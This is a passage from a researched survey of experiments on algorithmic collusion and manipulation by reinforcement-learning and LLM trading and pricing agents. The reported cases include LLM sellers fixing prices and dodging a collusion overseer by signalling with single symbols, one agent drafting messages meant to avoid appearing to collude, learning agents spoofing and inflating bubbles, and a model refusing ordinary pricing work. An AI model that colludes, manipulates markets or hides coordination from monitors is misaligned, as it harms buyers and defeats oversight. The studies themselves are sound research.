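The learning error is the bias against large orders that Dou and colleagues' theory allows for. Suppose a program can buy either 40 units or 10. In an ordinary round, the large order earns $60 and the small one $52, and the program estimates both correctly. Its learning rate is 0.5, and for simplicity it ignores future rounds. Occasionally, noise traders move the price by $1, which raises or lowers the profit by $40 on the large order and $10 on the small one.

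With good luck, the large order earns $100, and the program's estimate for it rises to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80. With bad luck, it earns $20, and the estimate falls to 40. The two errors are equally big, but they have different effects if three ordinary rounds follow.

| | Estimate for the large order after good luck | Estimate for the large order after bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| Before the noise | 60 | 60 |
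| After the noise | 80 | 40 |
| One round later | 70 | 40 |
| Two rounds later | 65 | 40 |
| Three rounds later | 62.5 | 40 |

The lucky program keeps placing the large order and so corrects its estimate, but the unlucky one now ranks the small order higher and leaves its mistaken estimate of 40 uncorrected. Bad rounds with the small order can't reverse that ranking, because the small order always earns at least $42. Random exploration might, but a single try in an ordinary round raises the large order's estimate only to 50, still below the small order's 52, and the program explores less over time. A program that still ranks the large order higher will drop it after one bad round.

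The programs in the main experiment had a learning rate of 0.01, so they stopped placing large orders after a run of bad luck rather than after a single loss. More noise makes such runs more damaging, which explains why the score rises with noise in this part of the range. Both speculators then trade less and earn more, which Goldstein describes as "artificial stupidity".

Neither speculator would punish a rival for trading more, so a better learner should be able to exploit a worse one. In an earlier version of the study, Dou and colleagues tested this by giving the two speculators different learning rates. A speculator with a low rate averages over more rounds, so luck distorts its estimates less. The table shows one speculator's profit gain at high noise.

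| | Rival's learning rate is 0.1 | Rival's learning rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Own learning rate is 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Own learning rate is 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The careful learner earns more than a hasty one would against either type of rival, and against a hasty rival it earns more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit. Two firms that each want the best program would therefore both choose the lower rate and end up at 0.2. This supports Calvano and colleagues' expectation that firms would drop programs that optimize badly.

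Dou and colleagues reply that the programs may settle on bad learning by themselves. In an extension, the programs learned which learning rate to use as well as how much to trade. They tended to choose high rates, which kept both speculators' profits up, so in effect they colluded over how well to learn. But a firm's engineers could set the rate themselves. They might still keep it high because learning at a lower rate takes more time and computing power, or because they never test one.

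### What collusion costs, and when it weakens

Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative. In the low-noise market, a score of 0.75 corresponds to orders about halfway between the competitive and cartel sizes, because profit rises little as orders shrink the rest of the way to the cartel size. The price is then about 58% of the way from the asset's average value to its true value, compared with half under a cartel and two thirds under competition. Liquidity also falls, which in this model means that an order from the noise traders leaves the market maker with a larger unwanted position.

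The noise level determines which investors lose the money that the speculators make. At the low level, each speculator earned about 54 a round, and the investors who ignore news lost the combined 108. At the high level, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. When noise was two and a half times higher still, the noise traders lost about 125, and the investors who ignore news made a profit of 16. In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein suggests that regulators could use such findings to decide which investors to protect. Most of these losses don't come from collusion, however. In the low-noise market, competing speculators would still have made about 98 of the 108, because they know what the asset is worth and the investors they trade against don't.

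More competitors weaken collusion. Dou and colleagues ran their market with two to nine speculators. The collusion score declined at both noise levels, starting from four speculators when noise was low. Prices became more informative and the market more liquid, relative to what a cartel would have produced. In the pricing experiment, collusion was still substantial with three or four sellers.

Programs with different learning rates can also collude, and some mismatched pairs do so more successfully than some identical ones. In the low-noise market, two speculators with a learning rate of 0.01 scored about 0.7, two with a rate of 0.1 scored 0.3, and a pair with rates of 0.1 and 0.001 scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The test of similarity was narrow because all the programs were Q-learners with the same order sizes and exploration schedule. If a firm bought its software from a different supplier,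 its program would differ from its rivals' in many more ways.

### How much depends on the algorithm

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) object that Q-learning with a table is too slow to matter in practice and that the results depend on the chosen settings. The speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one trade a second, day and night, that would take between eight months and nearly 1,600 years.

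Dou and colleagues answer that no sensible firm would train such a program in a live market. Hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first, just as developers train self-driving cars on virtual roads. Simulation makes long training practical: a full experiment of 1,000 sessions took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. But in both experiments, each program learned alongside the rival it ended up colluding with. A fund that trains in private must guess how competitors behave, and two programs trained separately may not have learned habits that let them collude when they meet.

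The evidence is mixed on how much collusion depends on the choice of settings. The pricing result held across all 10,000 combinations of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. The trading results varied more. When Dou and colleagues changed the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, the collusion score ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 at low noise and from 0.1 to 0.9 at high noise. Collusion appeared in almost all settings, but it was weak in some and nearly vanished at high noise when the learning rate was very low.

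Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) are among those who suspect that synchronized exploration leads to the collusion. In these experiments the programs all start by acting at random and become less random on the same schedule, so each forms its early estimates against a rival that is also acting at random. Dou and colleagues' explanation of the price trigger lends this some support, since small orders eventually win out because of estimates left over from the random phase. But synchronized exploration would not by itself explain why Calvano and colleagues' programs ended up so close to the best reply to each other, or why they punished a forced price cut. It may help programs find a collusive arrangement that punishment then keeps in place.

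Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) studied programs that update the entries for every price after each round by working out what the other prices would have earned. Prices then end up much closer to the competitive level. Dou and colleagues point out that this method requires an accurate model of the market, which a trader seldom has. A shop that knows its customers well might come closer to having one.

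Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in Asker and co-authors' work that update one entry at a time also explore differently from their own, mechanically rather than at random. One mechanical scheme starts with estimates that are far too high, so the program tries another option whenever one turns out worse than estimated. Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs that update one entry at a time do learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. Both sides could be right about the algorithms they studied, in which case the risk of collusion depends on design choices that outsiders can't see.

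Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that can generalize from one situation to similar ones. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that deep learners settled nearer to competition than Q-learners with tables. This seriously limits how far the older results apply, because firms in complicated markets are more likely to use networks than tables. But more capable programs don't always compete more. Dou and colleagues found that giving their programs more information, such as longer price histories or past orders, strengthened price-trigger collusion. They also report that programs able to plan ahead learned to manipulate prices.

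Goldstein argues that simulations of this kind are better evidence about real markets than laboratory experiments on people, because a program can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. A Q-learner won't behave better because someone is watching, but it will behave differently in a different market, and real markets have changing conditions, many kinds of trader, and managers who switch off programs that lose money.

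### High prices in an electricity market

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (August 2026) tests deep learners in a market with more realistic physical limits. Four generators repeatedly bid to supply electricity to a small network, and an operator buys the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. Each generator learns how steeply to raise its bid above its true cost as its output grows. It sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every point on the network, but not its rivals' bids.

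The study covers 18 versions of this market, with three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and power lines that do or don't limit the flow. Training took 100,000 rounds, far fewer than the speculators needed. When the lines imposed no limits, prices rose only modestly above the level they would reach if every generator bid its true cost, but they rose much further when the lines did limit the flow. The generators could produce 157 megawatts together and demand never exceeded 96, so there was no overall shortage. But when a line is full, customers beyond it have to buy from whichever generator can still reach them, and that generator can charge more without help from its rivals.

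The study tested three of the high-priced markets more closely by forcing one generator to cheat by bidding for immediate profit. In the two markets with low demand, rivals cut their bids, which reduced the cheating generator's profit, and later raised them again. In one of these markets, a third rival hardly changed its bids, perhaps because the other two could punish the cheating without it. In the remaining market, which had medium demand, no clear punishment followed, and the generator kept its gains from cheating. The study attributes the high prices there to the limits of the network rather than collusion.

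In a second test, all the generators repeatedly took turns switching to their immediately most profitable bid. In the two low-demand markets, switching was profitable at first but then left the generators generally worse off than before, as would happen if a cartel collapsed. The medium-demand market did not follow this pattern.

The researchers also retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on the future. Punishment disappeared from the two markets that had shown it, but bids did not fall consistently, so most of the high electricity prices may not have depended on punishment. In the trading experiment, by contrast, the speculators' extra profit disappeared when they could no longer see the last price.

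These tests show that deep learners can acquire something like enforcement, though under favourable conditions. During training, the networks that evaluated each generator's bids could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not share. The researchers also chose the three markets because they looked suspicious, so we can't use the result of two out of three to estimate how common such behaviour would be.

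## Experiments with LLM agents: collusion and herding

A Q-learning program sets prices hundreds of thousands of times before it settles on a strategy. An LLM agent can start straight away because its model's training data contained a great deal about pricing, competition and price wars. The objection that learning takes too long to matter therefore doesn't apply to LLM agents.

In some experiments the agents see only prices and their own results, and in others they can also message each other. The agents were not told to negotiate in any of the main experiments. Telling them to would have tested little more than whether they follow instructions.

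### Two sellers that cannot talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents into Calvano and colleagues' market. Demand is the same, so the competitive price is again 1.47 and the cartel price 1.92. Every round, each agent receives a prompt with its cost, the prices of the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the agent also writes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, and reads them in the next round. It isn't told the demand formula or that its rival is a program, and it can't send messages.

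The researchers first tested each of five models as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 failed in two of its three runs because it refused to set prices, once on the grounds that its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

The main experiment therefore used GPT-4 with two prompts. Both made maximizing the user's long-run profit the agent's top priority and encouraged it to explore. The cautious version also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting version allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

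The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69. This corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.55 on Calvano and colleagues' scale, where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. With the cautious prompt, the sellers earned close to cartel profits. In some runs they charged more than a cartel would, which earns sellers less than the cartel price and costs customers more.

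The undercutting prompt gave its agents no new information. Agents with the cautious prompt answered yes all 20 times when researchers asked whether pricing below the competitor typically sells more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. In *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) also found prices above the competitive level in a two-seller market without messages, and their results differed between English and Portuguese prompts. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival shifted an agent's pricing by changing only how market data was presented, not the numbers.

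Theory predicts less collusion among impatient sellers, so Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. This barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 over 12 runs, against 1.689 before, though the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. The test of patience is weak, because even somebody who discounts next year's income by only 1% prefers to have the money sooner.

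In February 2026 the researchers repeated the cautious prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43. This result is still far from competition, but it is less collusive than GPT-4's, which was close to a full cartel with the same prompt.

In another experiment, an agent with the cautious prompt competed against one with the undercutting prompt. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the cautious agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself and earned less than its rival. In a separate auction experiment, two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the agents were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6%, which is nearly full competition, when they were told that higher bids win more often.

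### Did the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues looked for evidence of enforcement in what the agents wrote and in how they priced.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 leaned towards avoiding one, and about 60% of the 221 came from agents with the cautious prompt. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, agents charged 0.039 more on average, roughly 5% of the cartel's markup. The replacement also wiped the agent's file of insights, which could have moved the price by itself. But when the researchers wiped the same file and used a sentence in favour of undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentence must have made a difference.

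This is good evidence that plans to avoid a price war raise prices. The evidence that a price war would have followed a price cut is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. If prices are in dollars, an agent with the cautious prompt responded to a rival's 10-cent cut by cutting its own price by about 1 cent in the next round and half a cent in the one after. An agent with the undercutting prompt cut by only 0.2 cents in the next round.

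This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, as they say. But the demand formula implies that a seller interested only in the current round would answer the same 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents, if it expected the rival's lower price to last. The agents responded with smaller cuts than such a seller would. Small responses can also sustain high prices, as in Brown and MacKay's example, so this doesn't rule out collusion. The pattern would also fit imitation, since an agent that doesn't know the demand formula could reasonably treat its rival's price as a hint about what customers will pay. A forced deviation test could separate these explanations better than a regression on past prices.

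### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by dividing markets between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), LLM agents run two firms and choose how much to make of two products, A and B. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit of it that the firms supply. In the main setting, one firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The agents see up to 15 past rounds, can't communicate, and don't know that the game stops after 50 rounds.

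In the competitive benchmark calculated from the formulas, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product and chooses the most profitable quantity, 60 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. The customers' gain, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, falls by a third.

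A firm that re-entered its rival's market would earn an extra $200 in the first round. If the rival then competed in both markets permanently, the earlier condition for holding back requires a discount factor of at least 200/556, or about 0.36, so even rather impatient firms could keep the markets divided.

In the GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the firms divided the market completely. The customers' gain fell to 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% under a perfect cartel, and neither firm returned to the market it had left. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents knew returning would bring retaliation. One agent wrote that it should watch for "sudden retaliation", but the agents may also have stayed away because they hadn't noticed the extra $200.

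The agents' prompt had also included a hint that making little or none of a product might be justified if this raised profit, especially when costs were high. Leaving a market, as this hint suggested, was not an obvious move, since a competing firm still earned $356 of its $1,444 from the expensive product.

The cost difference can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 split the market, because the model also did so when the costs were $49 and $50. Lin and colleagues ran it five times at each of three randomness settings, both with the original costs and with all costs equal to $50. They found significantly more market division than competition would produce. Many of the six models they tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers.

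### Sellers that differ from each other

Lin and colleagues always paired a model with a copy of itself, and Fish and colleagues did so in most of their runs. Real competitors would probably differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one difference between agents at a time, in a pricing game without messages. Their agents used the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt made them patient or short-sighted by setting how far ahead they should maximize profit.

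| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted LLM agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| Patient LLM agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Patient LLM agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
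| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

The two short-sighted agents show that an LLM can price competitively when its instructions lead it to. The mild preference for early profit that Fish and colleagues tested did not have this effect, so an instruction probably has to shorten the agent's time horizon outright.

Most of the differences have the effect theory predicts, since a single short-sighted seller can break a cartel, and a seller with little data on its rival's prices can't tell when to punish the rival. In both cases, though, prices stayed somewhat above the competitive level.

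Keppo and colleagues say that pairing an LLM agent with a Q-learner disrupts collusion entirely, because neither can interpret the other's signals. The prices alone don't fully support this claim. Prices were up 8% when the Q-learner was still learning, slightly more than the 7% for unequal data, which they class as medium collusion. However, their classification also considers whether prices settle, and prices in the mixed pairs never settled within 1,000 rounds.

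The jump to 36% with three sellers seems odd, since more competitors should weaken a cartel. Part of it may arise because the increase is measured against the competitive price, which falls when a seller is added, so the same high price counts as a larger increase. Three agents also took longer to coordinate than two, and sustained collusion had disappeared by the time there were five.

Differences in ability did not help customers. When a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) competed with one with 14 billion, the larger settled on a high price and the smaller followed it. A competition authority that counted on firms buying different models would need to know how the models differ. Giving agents different instructions may be no more reliable, since Fish and colleagues found that such pairs still charged more than competitors would.

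### When sellers can send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let agents communicate. Five buyers and five sellers, all LLM agents, traded an unnamed metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. An agent could trade one lot per round, at a price halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. The researchers prompted the sellers to maximize profitability by the end of the session.

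When messaging was on, each seller could write to all the others once a round. The prompt didn't suggest a topic and allowed silence, but the form sellers filled in each round had a space for planning a message, a slight nudge to send one. The researchers ran 10 sessions with messages and 10 without, using GPT-4.1. They then added an overseer, a warning from the chief executive, or both to the version with messages. Dividing the sellers' profit by their average margin gives a rough estimate of how many lots they sold, out of a possible 150.

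| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 40 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 60 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 20 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 30 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher and more similar prices, and another model that read their reasoning rated them as more coordinated. But they seem to have sold only about half as many lots as sellers that could not, and they earned less on average. These averages are uncertain. The 95% range for profit was $381 to $521 with messages and $385 to $919 without. Still, none of these groups came near the $1,500 they could have shared by selling every lot at $90, either because they were bad at running a cartel or because the buyers,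 which were also LLM agents, resisted it effectively.

Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would let everybody trade, so $90 is more a fair split of the gains from trade than a prediction of the price under competition. An average price of $90.52 is weak evidence of collusion by itself, and the messages and coordination ratings are better evidence.

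The overseer was another agent, which read the sellers' messages and rated them for collusion. The sellers' prompt warned that colluding could cost them their licence. After a top rating, the system cut every message to five characters. Prices fell and became more varied, although some sellers kept communicating with single symbols such as "~", apparently for holding prices, and "↓" for lowering them. One planned a message that would seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". We can't tell whether the warning, the monitoring or the shorter messages did most to lower prices, because the sellers faced all three.

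The chief executive's message said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades and would decommission sellers with poor margins. Prices rose to about $96 with or without the overseer. Agrawal and colleagues found high coordination ratings from the start, but acknowledge that, without colluding, each seller may have become reluctant to cut prices. This seems likely, because a seller judged on its average price does best by turning down low-priced trades, whatever the others do, and these sellers traded very little.

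Prices also varied with the model. GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44 per lot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers $88.63, because Claude compromised more readily with buyers. A mix of the two averaged $89.37 and made the highest total profit, though the ranges again overlap.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post by the LessWrong user lechmazur, describes more blatant agreements. Three buyers and three sellers, told to maximize cumulative profit, submitted sealed bids for eight rounds and had an optional chat channel. Sellers used it to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning the best trades. One wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

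OpenAI's o3 rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 75% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 3. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. The post doesn't state the number of games or compare prices with those in an auction without chat, so it documents the offers and agreements better than the harm to buyers.

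Some of the ratings are also debatable. When the experimenter blocked chat between sellers, some agents arranged prices with buyers instead. In one case, a seller agreed to ask 40 and a buyer agreed to bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. This arrangement shut out rivals in a sealed auction and was rated 9 out of 10, but in most markets a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are just bargaining.

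### What "maximize profit" already asks for

In a repeated market, patient sellers can often earn more by competing less, so an agent instructed to maximize long-run profit could collude simply by following its prompt. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents, which also maximized profit but over a shorter horizon, priced competitively.

The prompts also omit things that a human manager with the same target would know about, such as competition law and the company's reputation. In the chat experiment, each agent was also told that it was solely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. These studies show that a profit goal can be enough to produce high prices or price-fixing messages. They provide less evidence about agents whose instructions also forbid coordinating with competitors. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions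 to avoid collusion, and lechmazur's post lists a firm antitrust rule as something still to try. ChatGPT assured Fish and colleagues that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers, but such an assurance is no substitute for testing.

A firm may also push its agent towards collusion without writing anything suspicious. Companies often improve prompts by trying variations and keeping those that perform best. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automated this process. An optimizer started from a default prompt and developed additional instructions over three rounds, with profit as the goal. The resulting instructions included coordination strategies, and the agents colluded more steadily than with the default prompt. They kept doing so in new markets with different demand, so the instructions contained something more general than the right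 price for one market.

How often this would happen in practice depends on who does the tuning. Instructions that raise both sellers' profits will tend to favour holding back from undercutting. But a firm that tunes its prompt against a rival it can't control might learn to undercut, since the undercutting agent earned higher profits in Fish and colleagues' mixed pairs.

### Following the crowd

Agents that all buy the same asset may be herding rather than colluding, and copying others can make sense. Suppose each investor has a private hint about whether an asset is good, and hints are right 70% of the time. Two investors have bought after good hints, and the third has a bad one. The bad hint cancels one of the good ones, so there is still a 70% chance that the asset is good. If the price hasn't moved, the third investor should buy too. In a real market, earlier purchases will usually have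 raised the price, which weakens the case for copying them.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested LLMs on a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 financial professionals. They averaged results from two Claude models, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Depending on the version of the experiment, the LLMs traded on their private information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded that information because of others' actions in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the LLMs did so, they mostly traded against the crowd.

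Hansen and Lee call trading on one's own information rational, but it doesn't always earn the most. The LLMs relied too heavily on their own hints and sometimes earned less because they ignored what other people's trades revealed. When the researchers added guidance on how to maximize profit, the agents followed the crowd when this was profitable, though still reluctantly. The human participants never received such guidance, but a bank would probably give its agents something similar, so the crowd-following seen with guidance may be the more realistic result.

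The rational behaviour also depended on the colours used to label the hints. The original experiment used neutral colours. Using green for good news and red for bad changed little, but when Hansen and Lee swapped the two, very few of the LLMs' decisions were rational.

Their experiment doesn't show what happens when many agents share a model. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Fortune that if only a few companies supply the models, large numbers of traders might buy at the same time. Clements calls this herding, but it could happen without any agent copying another, so a reluctance to copy wouldn't prevent it.

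In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) observed markets made up entirely of such agents, using 14 models in all. In most sessions, 20 agents running on the same model traded shares of one stock for 20 rounds. In others, two models supplied 12 agents each. Every agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash. Cash earned 5% interest per round, and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round. A share was therefore worth 14, because 0.7 is 5% of 14, and it kept that value because the experimenters bought back all the shares at the end.

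The agents had enough information to work this out, but price bubbles still formed in some sessions. The agents based their forecasts heavily on recent price changes and traded on those forecasts more consistently than human investors tend to. Like people, they also sold winning shares too readily and held losing ones too long. During bubbles, some wrote that they were chasing momentum or planning to ride the bubble. The bubbles were smaller when prompts were designed to suppress such habits and bigger when prompts encouraged them.

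This result need not contradict Hansen and Lee's, because their agents had private hints to rely on, while Ouyang and Sui's all saw the same market history. An agent can resist copying other traders and still expect a rising price to keep rising. Results on bubbles do conflict, however. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Henning and co-authors in which LLM traders kept prices near the asset's true value.

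Collusion isn't needed to explain why agents moved together in either market experiment. The agents in a bubble weren't restraining themselves for a shared profit, and some stood to lose when the price fell. An investigator who sees many agents buy at once would want to know whether they had the same model, news or price chart before looking for a cartel.

Central banks have begun to study this kind of correlation. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. The project is building a simulated financial market in which LLM agents manage portfolios, and it will compare them with rule-based managers under the same conditions. It will examine how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under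 way at the end of August 2026, and BIS had not published any results.

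## Experiments on manipulation by learning agents and LLM agents

Collusion takes at least two agents. One agent can manipulate a market alone, as long as other traders react to what it does.

### Why false orders move prices

Take a share with a best bid of $50.05 and orders waiting for 2,000 shares on each side of the book. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Many traders watch the imbalance between the two sides:

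imbalance = (shares wanted − shares offered) / (shares wanted + shares offered)

Suppose a market has orders to buy 2,000 shares and orders to sell 2,000. The order imbalance, which is the difference between buy and sell orders divided by their total, is 0. A spoofer with 1,000 shares to sell enters false orders to buy 8,000 at $50.04, which raises the imbalance to (10,000 − 2,000) / 12,000, or 0.67. Traders who have noticed that prices tend to rise when buy orders exceed sell orders then bid higher. If they raise their bids by 3 cents times the imbalance, the increase is 2 cents. The spoofer sells at $50.07 instead of $50.05, gains $20 and cancels the false orders.

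The traders who raised their bids were acting reasonably, because genuine buy orders carry information and a trader who ignored them would lose out to those who didn't. Spoofing exploits a habit that is profitable in a market without manipulation.

Spoofing can also lose money. If a large seller arrives before the spoofer cancels, the spoofer ends up owning 8,000 unwanted shares, and a further fall of 2 cents costs $160. Spoofing is then profitable on average only if this happens in fewer than one in nine attempts. A learning agent can find out whether spoofing is profitable by trying it, provided that it is allowed to place and cancel orders, its reward counts profit, and other traders respond to the order book.

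Experiments on manipulation by learning agents and LLM agents can show different things, depending on whether the researchers told the agents to manipulate, rewarded them for something close to manipulation, or merely left them free to manipulate.

### Spoofing by trial and error

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to manipulate. They modelled spoofing, as well as pinging, which is sending small orders to find out whether a large hidden order is waiting. Because they set out to model manipulators, their work provides little evidence about whether a trader with no such purpose would start to manipulate.

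Takanobu Mizuta studied that question in 2020 using an artificial market and a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best-performing strategies. The algorithm learned to manipulate the market, although Mizuta had not intended it to. Álvaro Cartea and co-authors later studied when a learning market maker would manipulate an order book. In their model, a market maker that is more willing to hold a large inventory manipulates more often, which makes sense if the main risk of a false order is that somebody fills it.

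In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a hand-coded spoofer into a simulated market and trained a program to recognize its sequences of orders. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a simple learning agent that only maximized profit, and the agent discovered by itself that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) notes that for this to happen, the agent has to be capable enough and some of the other traders have to be reading the order book.

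In the last part of the 2023 study, Byrd used the recognition program to adjust the agent's rewards and steer it away from spoofing. The agent still made money, but less than it could have by spoofing. A firm that trains its agent this way therefore gives up some profit, and it may also miss manipulation that looks different from the hand-coded spoofer's.

### Bubbles built by planning agents

In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's collusion experiment, every asset expired at the end of its round, so nobody could buy early, push up the price and sell later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) outlines a second study by the same economists in which traders can do this. A few informed speculators trade alongside trend-followers and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs would normally correct a wrong price but can trade only within limits.

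The speculators are again Q-learners, but these can plan. Goldstein calls the earlier programs reactive because they only respond to past outcomes. The design of the new ones gives them some structure for anticipating events, including how an order placed now will change the situation they face later.

In a small invented market, the price rises $1 above the share's value for every 100 shares that speculators and trend-followers hold between them. Trend-followers hold 50 shares for each dollar the price rose in the previous round.

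| Round | What happens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The share is worth $100 and nobody holds any | $100 |
| 1 | News raises its value to $110, and two speculators buy 200 shares each | $114 |
| 2 | Trend-followers buy 700 shares, and both speculators sell | $117 |
| Later | Trend-followers sell out | $110 |

The speculators pay $114 for a share they know is worth $110, but together they still make $1,200. Without the trend-followers, they would have sold at $110 and lost $1,600. Their purchases therefore fail the test of whether an order would be worth placing if nobody reacted to it. A program that can anticipate the trend-followers' response has a reason to buy in the first round, even though buying then looks like a mistake.

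The simulated speculators behaved much like this after a real rise in value. Goldstein reports that neither competing traders nor reactive Q-learners did so. The planning programs could also drive a price below its value and then buy back. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of a bubble as a "crash-like reversal".

Dou gives two reasons why such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. First, a plan that suited everyone at the start stops suiting them once the bubble is large. In the example, a speculator who sells just before the other gets $119 and leaves the partner with $117. Second, cheating is hard to punish when no large bubble forms, presumably because there is then little profit to take away from the cheat.

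The programs overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein says these resemble the price triggers in the collusion study, where an unusual price sets off aggressive trading, but that such triggers alone can't sustain the more complex scheme. The speculators didn't communicate, weren't told to manipulate, and were rewarded only for profit.

The researchers supplied the planning ability and the trend-followers. Dou says the programs settled on these destabilizing strategies when trend-following was strong. How far the result applies to a real market therefore depends on how much money trend-followers invest there, and on whether they keep buying as prices rise after losing some of it.

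### When the reward contains the manipulation

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained trading agents, including a "manipulator", using about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. They assumed a market run by automated market makers, which set prices by formula. Each agent could be out of the market, half invested or fully invested, and earned a reward based on its risk-adjusted return after costs. A "rational" agent also lost reward for volatility and frequent trading. A "herd-follower" got a bonus for following the recent trend. The manipulator got a bonus for every change in its position and gave little weight to the distant future. The researchers intended this combination as a rough stand-in for wash trading and front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order).

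The manipulator had the fewest episodes of stress, but they lasted the longest. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that if further tests confirm the link, regulators should prioritize monitoring for abnormal turnover.

This finding is weak evidence about manipulation. "Stress" here means hours in which the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%, so the finding concerns the agent's losses, not the market's. The agents traded at historical prices that their orders couldn't move, and each trained separately, so the manipulator had no one to mislead and heavy trading only added to its costs.

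The researchers gave the manipulator a bonus for trading rapidly, so its rapid trading is not evidence that manipulation was profitable. Without the bonus, it might have traded no more than the others. Byrd's spoofer and the planning speculators had a reason to manipulate only if it made money, so their behaviour is evidence that it did. Aldridge and colleagues also based their results on one training run per configuration and on looking at charts, and they describe the results as motivation for later tests.

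### Influencing other traders with posts

Spoofing misleads traders through the order book, but an agent with a language model can also mislead them by writing to them. Byrd (2025) tested this by replaying real Nasdaq orders for nine securities in a simulated exchange and adding two traders.

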